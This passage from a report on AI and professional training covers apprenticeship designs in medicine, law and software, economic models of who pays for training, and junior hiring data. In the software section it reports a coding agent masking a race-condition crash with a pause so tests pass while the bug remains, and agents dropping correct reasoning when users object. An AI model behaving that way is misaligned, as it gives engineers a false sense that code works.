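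*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* similarly proposes that surgical training programmes assess reasoning without AI as a separate competency, alongside technical ability and communication. Trainees would have to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, explain why an AI recommendation might be wrong, and overrule it when the clinical findings support a different conclusion.

The proposal combines the ability to work well without AI and the ability to work well with an AI that is sometimes wrong. These don't always go together, as the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues showed, so a supervisor needs to test each one separately.

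| Without AI | With an AI that is sometimes wrong | What the supervisor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Let the trainee handle such cases alone, with AI |
| Passes | Fails | Let the trainee work alone without AI, and keep reviewing work done with it |
| Fails | Passes | Find out whether the errors were ones that a lookup finds, and give more unaided practice |
| Fails | Fails | Keep supervising both kinds of work |

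The test with AI has to include enough errors to estimate a trainee's catch rate precisely. A trainee who catches eight errors out of ten might have a true catch rate between about 44% and 97%. Catching 40 out of 50 narrows the range to between about 66% and 90%, but writing 50 realistic errors for each task is a lot of work.

AI-written notes may be a good place to start, since hospitals already produce many of them. *From authoring to editing* describes how schools could teach and assess the review of such notes. Students would talk to a simulated patient while an AI system wrote the record, then check it for wrong facts, omissions, invented details and statements attributed to the wrong person. Because students took part in the conversation, they can notice what the AI left out, which is an advantage over most tests with planted errors.

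### Preceptors for software engineers

Two senior Microsoft engineers, Russinovich and Hanselman, present the most detailed design for software apprenticeships in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* (2026). They propose that companies keep hiring beginners, accept that the beginners will slow the team down at first, and pair them with trained senior engineers called preceptors. The term comes from nursing, according to LeadDev.

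In one example of what beginners need to learn to catch, a program was crashing because of a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. A coding agent tried to fix it by making the program pause briefly. A pause can change the timing enough to stop the crash in tests while the bug remains, and a beginner might well approve the change.

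When the engineer challenged this fix, the agent abandoned its faulty reasoning. But Russinovich and Hanselman point out that agents also abandon correct reasoning when a user suggests it is mistaken, so a beginner can't find out who is right by arguing with the agent. In another example, the engineer told the agent to add pauses so that the crash would happen more often and be easier to study. The engineer had to understand the bug to know that adding pauses was good practice here but a mistake in the earlier fix.

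Under the plan, a beginner would work on a real product and spend part of the week prompting, debugging and reviewing code with the preceptor. When the beginner worked alone, the coding assistant would run in a learner's mode. It would ask the beginner to guess the cause of a problem before it wrote any code, explain the code it wrote, quiz the beginner on the main decisions and keep a record of weak points. The preceptor would read the chat logs to choose what to work on next. Each preceptor would have three to five beginners, compared with about ten people for a team lead in a traditional organisation, and the programme would last at least a year.

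Reading the logs is probably the most useful new idea in the plan. A preceptor who read them could notice within days which beginners delegate everything to the AI, a pattern Shen and Tamkin identified from screen recordings. But like other records of AI use, the logs would not show what a beginner can do alone.

There is less reason to expect the learner's mode to help much by itself. Students who used the hint-giving chatbot in the trial by Bastani and colleagues did no better on the exam than students without AI. Any gain over the old apprenticeship would more likely come from the preceptor.

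InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) notes that the article is a peer-reviewed opinion piece. The article reports no results from a preceptor programme. Its productivity evidence shows why companies are tempted to do without beginners. Seven part-time engineers at Microsoft built a preview of a new product in ten weeks, with AI generating 98% of its more than 110,000 lines of code. Microsoft also sells coding assistants, so it benefits if companies see the answer as mentoring rather than using less AI.

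### Defending the AI's draft

In law, the most common proposal is for a junior and a senior to check an AI draft together. For example, a junior might ask the firm's AI whether a client can enforce a clause, read the cases it cites, correct the draft and mark the passages they doubt. The next day, a partner goes through the draft with the junior and asks why they kept one case and removed another. The junior later explains the final version to the client while the partner listens.

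IMD's *How to build judgment when AI does the work* (2026), an article from a Swiss business school, describes firms where juniors already bring the AI's output to a meeting, along with what they changed, what they doubt and what still needs checking. It also explains that managers have to teach differently because they used to show juniors how they thought by editing the juniors' drafts, which is harder when AI writes the first draft. A partner who corrects an AI-written paragraph may improve the memo without correcting anything the junior believed.

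Asking juniors to defend a draft works only if the defence is their own. But a junior can ask the AI what the partner is likely to object to and memorise answers to those objections. A partner can make this harder by changing the facts during the conversation, such as by asking whether the answer would change if the client had paid late.

### Copying medical residency

Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, wants other professions to copy the way hospitals train doctors. In *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* (2026), she describes residency as a job whose main purpose is learning. Residents examine patients and propose treatment from the start, and senior doctors explain their reasoning and gradually give them more freedom.

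Under one proposal, junior lawyers would stop spending years reviewing documents and drafting contracts. They would shadow negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and gradually take the lead in cases, and a mentor would discuss their choices with them afterwards. Junior consultants would attend client presentations from their first day, watch how seniors handle objections, and later give presentations themselves. Firms that automate entry-level jobs would help pay for this training.

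The comparison leaves out much of what makes residency work. Residents spend most of their time on ordinary patients, taking histories, writing notes and ordering tests, and senior doctors supervise that work. Kinder's proposal would keep the supervision but remove most of the routine cases. A junior who watches a negotiation without having read many contracts may not understand why the partner gave way on one clause and fought over another. The proposal therefore needs something to replace the reading, such as the practice without AI that Lord Sales wants.

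New solicitors in England and Wales already need two years of qualifying work experience, something like a medical residency, but British lawyers still worry about their juniors' judgment. Medical residency is also changing. A September 2026 commentary in Medical Economics calls supervised training medicine's "built-in defense" against losing the work its beginners do, but adds that residents already use AI and that programmes are still deciding how to include it.

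### When surgeons no longer needed a second pair of hands

Robotic surgery is an earlier case of trainees attending the work but doing less of it. In open surgery, the surgeon needs help to hold tissue aside, cut and stitch, so a resident takes part from early on and gradually does more. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can often finish the operation without the resident. The surgeon can choose to let the resident take over, but this usually makes the operation slower.

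*Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane's study of how residents coped with robotic surgery, found that the approved way of learning, in which residents take on more of the work as they improve, worked well in open surgery but failed in robotic surgery. Residents got "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane told UC Santa Barbara, where he worked. He spent two years watching surgeons and trainees in hundreds of robotic and traditional operations at five hospitals, and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals.

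Only a minority of trainees became competent, and they did so by breaking or bending the usual rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early and got less general training as a result. They rehearsed away from patients, although their teachers valued practice on real ones. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy required an expert to supervise them closely. Hospitals neither forbade nor punished any of this. Beane concludes that these practices contributed to narrowly specialised surgeons and a growing shortage of experts.

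This is discouraging for Kinder's proposal, because the residents who mostly watched were shadowing experts, as her junior lawyers would. It also complicates plans for closer supervision, since the successful residents had spent time struggling alone. Some may have succeeded because they were more talented or determined, and an observational study can't separate that from how they practised. A law firm can let juniors struggle alone more safely than a hospital can, by giving them a small matter to handle and reviewing their advice before it reaches the client.

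Surgical robots and AI can both reduce a senior's need for a junior's help, although a surgical robot makes no diagnosis and operating it is partly a manual skill. A partner who can get a research note from AI in a few minutes no longer needs a junior to write it, so the junior gets that practice only if the partner chooses to provide it.

### Junior bankers who ran the software

Using analytical software in an investment bank is closer to the work of checking AI output. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports a two-year study of four groups of bankers who used software to analyse companies and deals. Every group had ways to confirm that an analysis was trustworthy, but they divided the work differently.

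In some groups of bankers, juniors gathered the data and ran the software, and only seniors interpreted the results. Neither understood the calculations, and both routinely took the software for granted. In the other groups, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. Both juniors and seniors in these groups knew about the algorithms and understood how they could affect an analysis. Anthony found that using the tools without understanding them affected the bankers' work and held back the juniors' expertise, with consequences for their careers.

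A senior's judgment doesn't necessarily make up for a junior's lack of it. In the groups that split the work, the seniors didn't understand the tools either, presumably because someone else ran them. Pinsent Masons divided the work in a similar way in the insolvency case. A firm that has juniors write the prompts and partners judge the answers may be repeating the weaker arrangement.

DEFT-AI and the joint review of drafts both have the junior interpret the result and a senior respond. The study supports this step, but indirectly. It covered only four groups in one bank, and the software they used performed calculations and did not write arguments. Nobody assigned the groups their way of working, so groups with more curious bankers might have both shared the interpretation and learned more about the tools.

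### Fewer hours of training, but the same kind of work

Another way to judge these designs is to ask how much routine work a profession can remove before its new members get worse. American hospitals ran something close to an experiment on this in 2003, when the body that accredits residency programmes limited residents to 80 hours a week and 30 hours a shift. Many doctors expected residents trained under the limits to be less well prepared.

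Jena, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs*, looked for signs of this in 485,685 patients aged 65 or over whom general internists treated in hospital between 2000 and 2012. They compared doctors in their first year of independent practice whose whole residency could have been affected by the reform with doctors who had reached that stage earlier. Because hospital care was also changing for other reasons, they compared the difference between these groups with the change among senior doctors over the same years.

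After adjustment, the gap between the groups was less than 0.1 percentage points, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Readmissions within 30 days stayed at 20.4% for patients of the new doctors and went from 20.1% to 20.5% for patients of the senior doctors. Jena and colleagues also found no link between the reform and the cost of care.

This suggests that not every hour of the old apprenticeship was necessary. Even at 80 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, three years of residency come to about 11,500 hours, and residents were probably often too tired to learn much during the hours that were cut. A law firm that cuts a junior's document review by a fifth may likewise do very little harm to their training.

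AI, though, can reduce residents' practice in reasoning without reducing their working hours. Suppose a resident saw ten patients a day before the reform and eight after it. The resident still had to work out what was wrong with all eight. If AI drafts the diagnosis for nine patients out of ten, the resident may still see ten but think only one through from the beginning. That could cut practice in reasoning by up to 90%. The reform can't show what a reduction of that size would do.

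Deaths and readmissions are also an imprecise measure of one doctor's judgment, because nurses, specialists and other colleagues catch many mistakes before they harm anyone. Elite Learning's *Reductions in residency training hours do not significantly affect quality* quotes Jena as saying that the findings should inform the debate but "may not end it". The findings apply only to internists. Surgeons may need more repetition, and researchers have seldom measured what surgical residents know. *Effects of the reduction of surgical residents' work hours*, a review of 24 American studies, includes ten on residents' experience in the operating room but only one on exam scores.

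### What law firms say about their juniors

LexisNexis, which sells legal research and AI tools, surveyed nearly 900 UK lawyers for a report called *Mentorship Gap*. Legal Cheek's *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers’ judgement* reports that 58% said AI helped them work faster, but only 2% believed it strengthened learning. Seventy-two percent said deep legal reasoning was the biggest skills gap among juniors, and 69% pointed to weak checking of sources.

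The survey measured opinions, not juniors' work, and experienced lawyers complained about juniors' reasoning long before AI. Without an earlier survey with the same questions, nobody can tell how much of the 72% is new. The 2% is also less favorable to AI than the trial results, some of which showed that people learned more with it. The answers are more useful as a sign of what firms might accept. Just over half of the lawyers supported exercises in which juniors check AI output against authoritative sources, and about 65% wanted juniors to treat AI as a "thinking partner" instead of a shortcut.

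Leaders of large law firms are no more certain of the solution. In 2026 the consultancy Positive Group and its partners, including Ashley Whillans of Harvard Business School, published interviews with 16 leaders from firms such as A&O Shearman, Baker McKenzie and White & Case. Legal Cheek reports that the researchers worried less about juniors losing dull work than about firms moving them into advanced work too early. One leader said there is now "less requirement to go and interrogate sources". Firms are putting more emphasis on critical thinking, but the researchers did not claim that any firm had worked out how juniors will gain a deep understanding of law.

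That warning applies to several of the redesigns. Kinder would send juniors to negotiations sooner, and IBM, according to IMD, has changed its junior developers' jobs to include less routine coding and more time with clients. Such work may teach juniors a great deal about clients, but it won't necessarily teach them to recognise a pause in code that hides a race condition, or a case that doesn't fit the facts.

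Hospitals and firms could test whether a redesigned programme makes people better at catching AI errors by giving its graduates and conventionally trained people the same set of AI-written work with known errors. None appears to have published such a comparison. It is still early, since Abdulnour and colleagues published DEFT-AI in August 2025, and residents who began a three-year programme that summer will not finish until 2028. But a programme that wants to make this comparison has to test graduates of the old system while they are still available.

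## Who pays to train people whose routine work AI does more cheaply

Every redesigned apprenticeship takes senior people's time, and most leave juniors doing less billable work. Juniors used to cover much of the cost of their training by doing routine work for less than it was worth. AI lowers the value of that work, so firms have less reason to hire beginners, even if they will need experienced checkers later. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, young people's employment has fallen behind, though nobody has shown how much of the gap is due to AI.

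### The old bargain

Long before AI, employers had reasons not to train people. In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker separated skills useful to only one employer from general skills that a worker can take to other employers. A firm that pays to teach general skills may lose the trainee to a rival, which can offer higher wages because it spent nothing on training. Becker concluded that workers would have to pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages.

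In the professions, revenue from juniors' routine work funded their training. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the example of law in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. An associate who billed 2,000 hours at $500 would bring in $1 million a year, before overheads and unpaid bills. The firm kept a good part of that while the associate learned the job, and it had usually recovered its costs by the time the associate left.

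If AI does half of the review and clients stop paying for those hours, the associate brings in $500,000, but their salary and the partner's teaching time cost the firm as much as before. Garicano said on the podcast of Epoch AI, a research organisation, that AI "devalues the currency" in which apprentices pay for their training, meaning their routine work.

### When training still pays

In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Luis Rayo of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management worked out when the bargain survives. In their model, a junior has no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later. The junior can also leave at any time and take what they have learned. The senior therefore teaches gradually, so that the junior always has a reason to stay. In the meantime, the senior keeps most of what the junior produces.

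AI does the simplest tasks almost for free, so a beginner has less to offer. But it also makes a fully trained person more productive, so there is more to gain from training one. The *expertise leverage ratio* compares these effects by dividing the value a trained person produces with AI by the value AI produces alone. When the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.718), apprenticeships are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. If a trained lawyer produces 300 units of value with AI and AI alone produces 100, the ratio is 3 and the guarantee holds. If AI alone produces 150, the ratio is 2, which is too low for the guarantee.

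A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces X = $300,000 a year and everyone discounts future money at r = 20% a year. A junior who earns nothing during training will stay only if what they could earn elsewhere keeps growing at 20% a year. Training that lasts T years must therefore start with a junior who can produce Xe^(−rT) a year. Discounted to the first day, the junior's total work is worth XTe^(−rT) to the firm. Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but from a junior who starts out producing less. The firm gains most when T = 1/r, which is five years here, and the junior then starts at X/*e*, or about $110,000 a year.

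If AI alone produces $100,000, the junior produces more than that from the first day, and the firm can train them as it did before. But if AI alone produces $150,000, the firm has no use for a junior who produces $110,000. It has to bring them up to $150,000 straight away, which leaves it less knowledge to offer in exchange for their work.

| AI alone produces | Ratio | Length of training | Value of the junior's work to the firm |
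|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $150,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
| $250,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | $228,000 |

With these made-up figures, the firm loses only 6% when the ratio drops from 3 to 2, and it may still do better than it did before AI. If the same lawyer had produced $200,000 without AI, training would have been worth $368,000 to the firm, less than the $520,000 it gets at a ratio of 2. A ratio below *e* therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't by itself make training unprofitable. Garicano and Rayo claim that below the threshold training gets shorter, because the senior has less knowledge to sell, and that further advances in AI could end the arrangement. The last row of the table shows how that could happen.

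The simplified version also counts the full value of a junior's work as soon as the junior overtakes AI. A firm that counted only what the junior added to AI's output would gain less, even at a ratio of 3.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that companies track both halves of the ratio for their own trainees. When Garicano spoke to Epoch AI, he knew of no estimate for any profession, and he agreed with his interviewer that one made three years earlier would already have been useless. He also conceded that the model assumes AI takes over the beginners' tasks first. If AI did the hard tasks and anyone could correct its mistakes on the rest, a firm would need a different kind of training.

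The ratio concerns whether firms will offer training. A shorter apprenticeship isn't necessarily worse, because seniors in the model deliberately teach slowly to keep juniors working for them, so the old apprenticeship lasted longer than the teaching required. Real juniors may still need some of that extra time to practise.

### Good jobs with weaker teachers

Garicano and Rayo consider one senior and one junior. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a whole economy in which juniors learn by working beside experts and later teach what they learned. Juniors compete to work with the best experts, but they can offer only their work in return, because wages cannot fall below zero. When AI takes over some of that work, the best experts need fewer juniors. The juniors they no longer need still find jobs and get practice, but they work for weaker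 experts and become weaker teachers.

In Ide's numerical illustration, automation cuts the number of juniors each expert needs from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, partly because machines do the tasks better and partly because more experts can produce when each needs fewer juniors. But growth per generation falls from about 30% to 10%. After three generations, output is roughly where it would have been without the automation, and after four it is 16% lower. Ide chose these values to show the mechanism, and they do not come from data on any profession.

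AI could instead spread knowledge faster if it saves the best experts enough supervision time that they take on more projects and more juniors in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but the only evidence on where displaced juniors go is anecdotal, such as reports of graduates joining smaller firms. A profession that counts only its junior posts could miss displacement, because the number of posts may stay the same while fewer juniors work with the people best able to teach them.

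### Savings first, losses later

*The Capability Transfer*, the October 2026 preprint in which Catrinescu argues for giving juniors work that AI can't do, also models how long a firm could go without noticing the damage. In her main scenario, the firm needs 19% fewer juniors in 2027 than in 2022, and its wage bill is 21% lower by 2035. It has enough senior people until 2032, and the loss from having too few of them is only 1.5% of the firm's work in 2035, but 9% in 2050.

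Catrinescu also models a firm that has juniors do, unaided, a fifth of the work AI can't cover. They do it less well than seniors would, so this firm loses 4.1% of its work in 2035, more than the firm that does nothing. By 2050 it loses 4.7%, about half as much as the firm that does nothing. A manager judged on the next three years, as managers in the model are, has no reason to give juniors this work.

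The dates deserve little weight. Catrinescu had to assume how quickly AI learns to do expert work, and the loss in 2050 ranges from 1.5% to 26% across her scenarios. Junior jobs reach their low point in 2027 because of how quickly she assumed firms would adopt AI. Her model also implies that firms should already need fewer seniors, but she acknowledges that payroll data show steady or rising employment of experienced workers. The order of events is more believable, because a firm saves a junior's salary the year it stops hiring, while the people it didn't hire would have taken years to become senior.

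### What has happened to hiring

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

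Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this, though it is what one would expect if juniors' work had lost its value. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. In a summary of the paper, they add that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They also found no widespread job loss.

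*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. According to Ide, it found that junior employment fell by 9% at the adopters relative to the others, while senior employment was unaffected. But a firm that wants to cut costs may both adopt AI and stop hiring beginners, so AI may not have caused the fall. The Stanford research institute SIEPR says other studies have found similar effects on young workers in the US and UK from 2022 onwards. That is early for generative AI to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022.

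Remote work, rather than AI, could explain why companies hire fewer beginners. In a study Ide cites, Emanuel and colleagues found that younger engineers at a large company received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. If beginners are harder to train at a distance, companies that let staff work from home have a reason to hire fewer of them, and AI can also do many of the jobs that people can do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after controlling for how common remote work is in each occupation. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though an occupation's average doesn't show whether a particular junior sits near anyone who can teach them.

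Catrinescu collects several broader statistics that are less alarming. Unemployment among recent American graduates was about 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Employers surveyed that spring planned to increase graduate hiring by 5.6%, after planning a small cut the previous autumn. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, judged that language models had played a limited part in young people's difficulties. A Danish study that Ide cites found widespread use of chatbots but little measurable effect on earnings. But graduate unemployment is a poor measure of training, because a would-be engineer who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. About 42% of recent American graduates were in jobs that don't usually require a degree.

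Legal hiring figures will take longer to show a change. The National Association for Law Placement reported that about 93% of 2024 American law graduates had jobs ten months later, the highest share it had recorded. Large firms in the US and England often recruit about two years ahead, so if firms are cutting back, as Vos said, some of the cuts may not show up in the number of new lawyers until 2028.

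Some companies have decided to hire more beginners. According to Catrinescu, who cites a news report, IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to have people to promote to senior jobs later. IBM's plan shows that a large company can see a business case for training, but it is not yet evidence that the recruits will learn to check AI's work, since their redesigned jobs involve less coding.

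### Why a firm may train too few checkers

A firm can refuse to train someone even when the profession as a whole would benefit. Suppose that training a checker costs a firm $200,000 more than the trainee's work brings in, and that ten years later this person catches an error that would have cost $600,000. At a discount rate of 8%, avoiding that loss is worth about $278,000 today, so the training is worthwhile for the profession. But if there is an even chance that the trainee will have moved to another firm by then, the expected benefit to the firm that paid is only about $139,000, so it loses money on average.

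The calculation also assumes that the firm bears the cost of the error. A contract clause may fail in court long after the partner who approved it has retired, and a radiologist may miss a cancer that another hospital later treats. Managers who never see the consequences have little reason to spend money to prevent them.

Becker's argument is incomplete, because firms do sometimes pay for general training. In *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), a study of German apprenticeships, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that an employer knows more than its rivals about how good its apprentices are, so it can keep the good ones for less than they are worth. The same may be true of people who check AI's work. A rival may not know which lawyers to poach, because from the outside a lawyer who catches AI's errors looks much like one who approves whatever the AI writes.

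Many reformers want tests that people take without AI. A public certificate based on these tests, showing who can catch errors, would help clients and hospitals, but rival firms could also use it to decide whom to hire. A firm would then have less reason to pay for the training, unless its competitors shared the cost.

### Ways to share the cost

| Remedy | Who pays | Effect on poaching | Main weakness |
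|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Taxpayers | The employer loses less when a trainee leaves | Employers may take the money and teach badly |
| Levy | Employers, whether or not they train | Firms that poach also contribute | It may pay for courses but not for supervisors' time |
| Training bond | Trainees who leave early | Leaving costs more | Trainees can get stuck in bad programmes |
| Regulator's requirement | Firms and their clients | Rivals have the same costs | Firms may take on fewer trainees |

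Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, already pays teaching hospitals more than $10 billion a year towards residents' salaries, supervision and the higher cost of treating patients there. A hospital therefore has a reason to keep its residents even if AI does some of their work. But Medicare pays by the number of residents, so a hospital gets the same amount whether they work through each case or approve the AI's diagnosis. Congress could make part of the money depend on how residents perform in tests taken without AI. Public funding can also be slow to adapt. In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would pay for at most hospitals, and it has added only a small number of places since.

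Taxpayers may be reluctant to subsidise training at a law firm that bills $500 an hour for its juniors. The case for subsidy is better for lawyers who will work in legal aid or the criminal courts, where clients can't cover the cost of training them. Garicano points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which he says refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. Such a scheme needs someone to check that the training teaches judgment, or firms will relabel ordinary work as training.

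A levy deals more directly with poaching. Since 2017, British employers with an annual pay bill above £3 million have paid 0.5% of the excess. In England they can spend the money on approved apprenticeships, and law firms have used it to train solicitors. But the money covers teaching and assessment, not wages, and losing routine work mainly makes it harder for a firm to pay the junior and the supervising partner. In January 2026 the government also stopped funding new master's-level apprenticeships, including the solicitor one, for most people aged 22 or over, so firms can no longer use the levy for most graduates who want to qualify this way. Garicano also suggests that competitors could set up a training consortium and share its costs. This would work like a voluntary levy, but firms could still stay out and recruit the people it trains.

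A training bond requires an employee who leaves early to repay some of the cost of their training. Airlines have used such bonds for pilots learning to fly a new type of aircraft. Kellogg Insight describes a variant in which trainees agree to work for lower pay for a time after they qualify. Either arrangement would help a firm recover its money, but the trainee bears the risk of poor training or a bad employer. California has banned many of these repayment agreements since January 2026. Garicano told Epoch AI that private loans are difficult too, because a lender can't repossess what someone has learned.

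Garicano mentioned professional football as an exception, since a club that trains a player can receive a fee when another club signs them. Law firms could try something similar, where a firm that hires a junior from another firm repays part of the training cost. The firms would then share the cost without charging the junior directly, although they might pay juniors less to offset the fee.

Rayo would prefer universities to train students until they are worth more than AI on their first day at work. This would shift some of the cost of training from employers to students and taxpayers. It would also require universities to teach judgment that people have mostly learned on the job, and there is still little evidence that simulated cases can teach it.

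Regulators could require firms to have people who are competent to check AI work. Most existing rules apply to the person who wants to qualify. A future solicitor needs qualifying work experience, for example, but no firm has to offer it. Aviation rules give employers a stronger reason to pay for training. Airlines pay for their pilots' regular simulator sessions because a pilot who misses the required checks cannot legally fly passengers. If lawyers or radiologists had to pass a test without AI help and a test of finding errors before approving certain kinds of AI work, firms and hospitals would have to train people to pass both tests or hire people trained elsewhere.

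A firm could still meet such a rule with one qualified partner who approves everything, like the judge in Vos's example with 1,000 machine recommendations. So the regulator would also need to limit how much work one person can approve. Most software companies have no licensing body that could impose either rule, but a large customer such as a bank could write both into its contracts.
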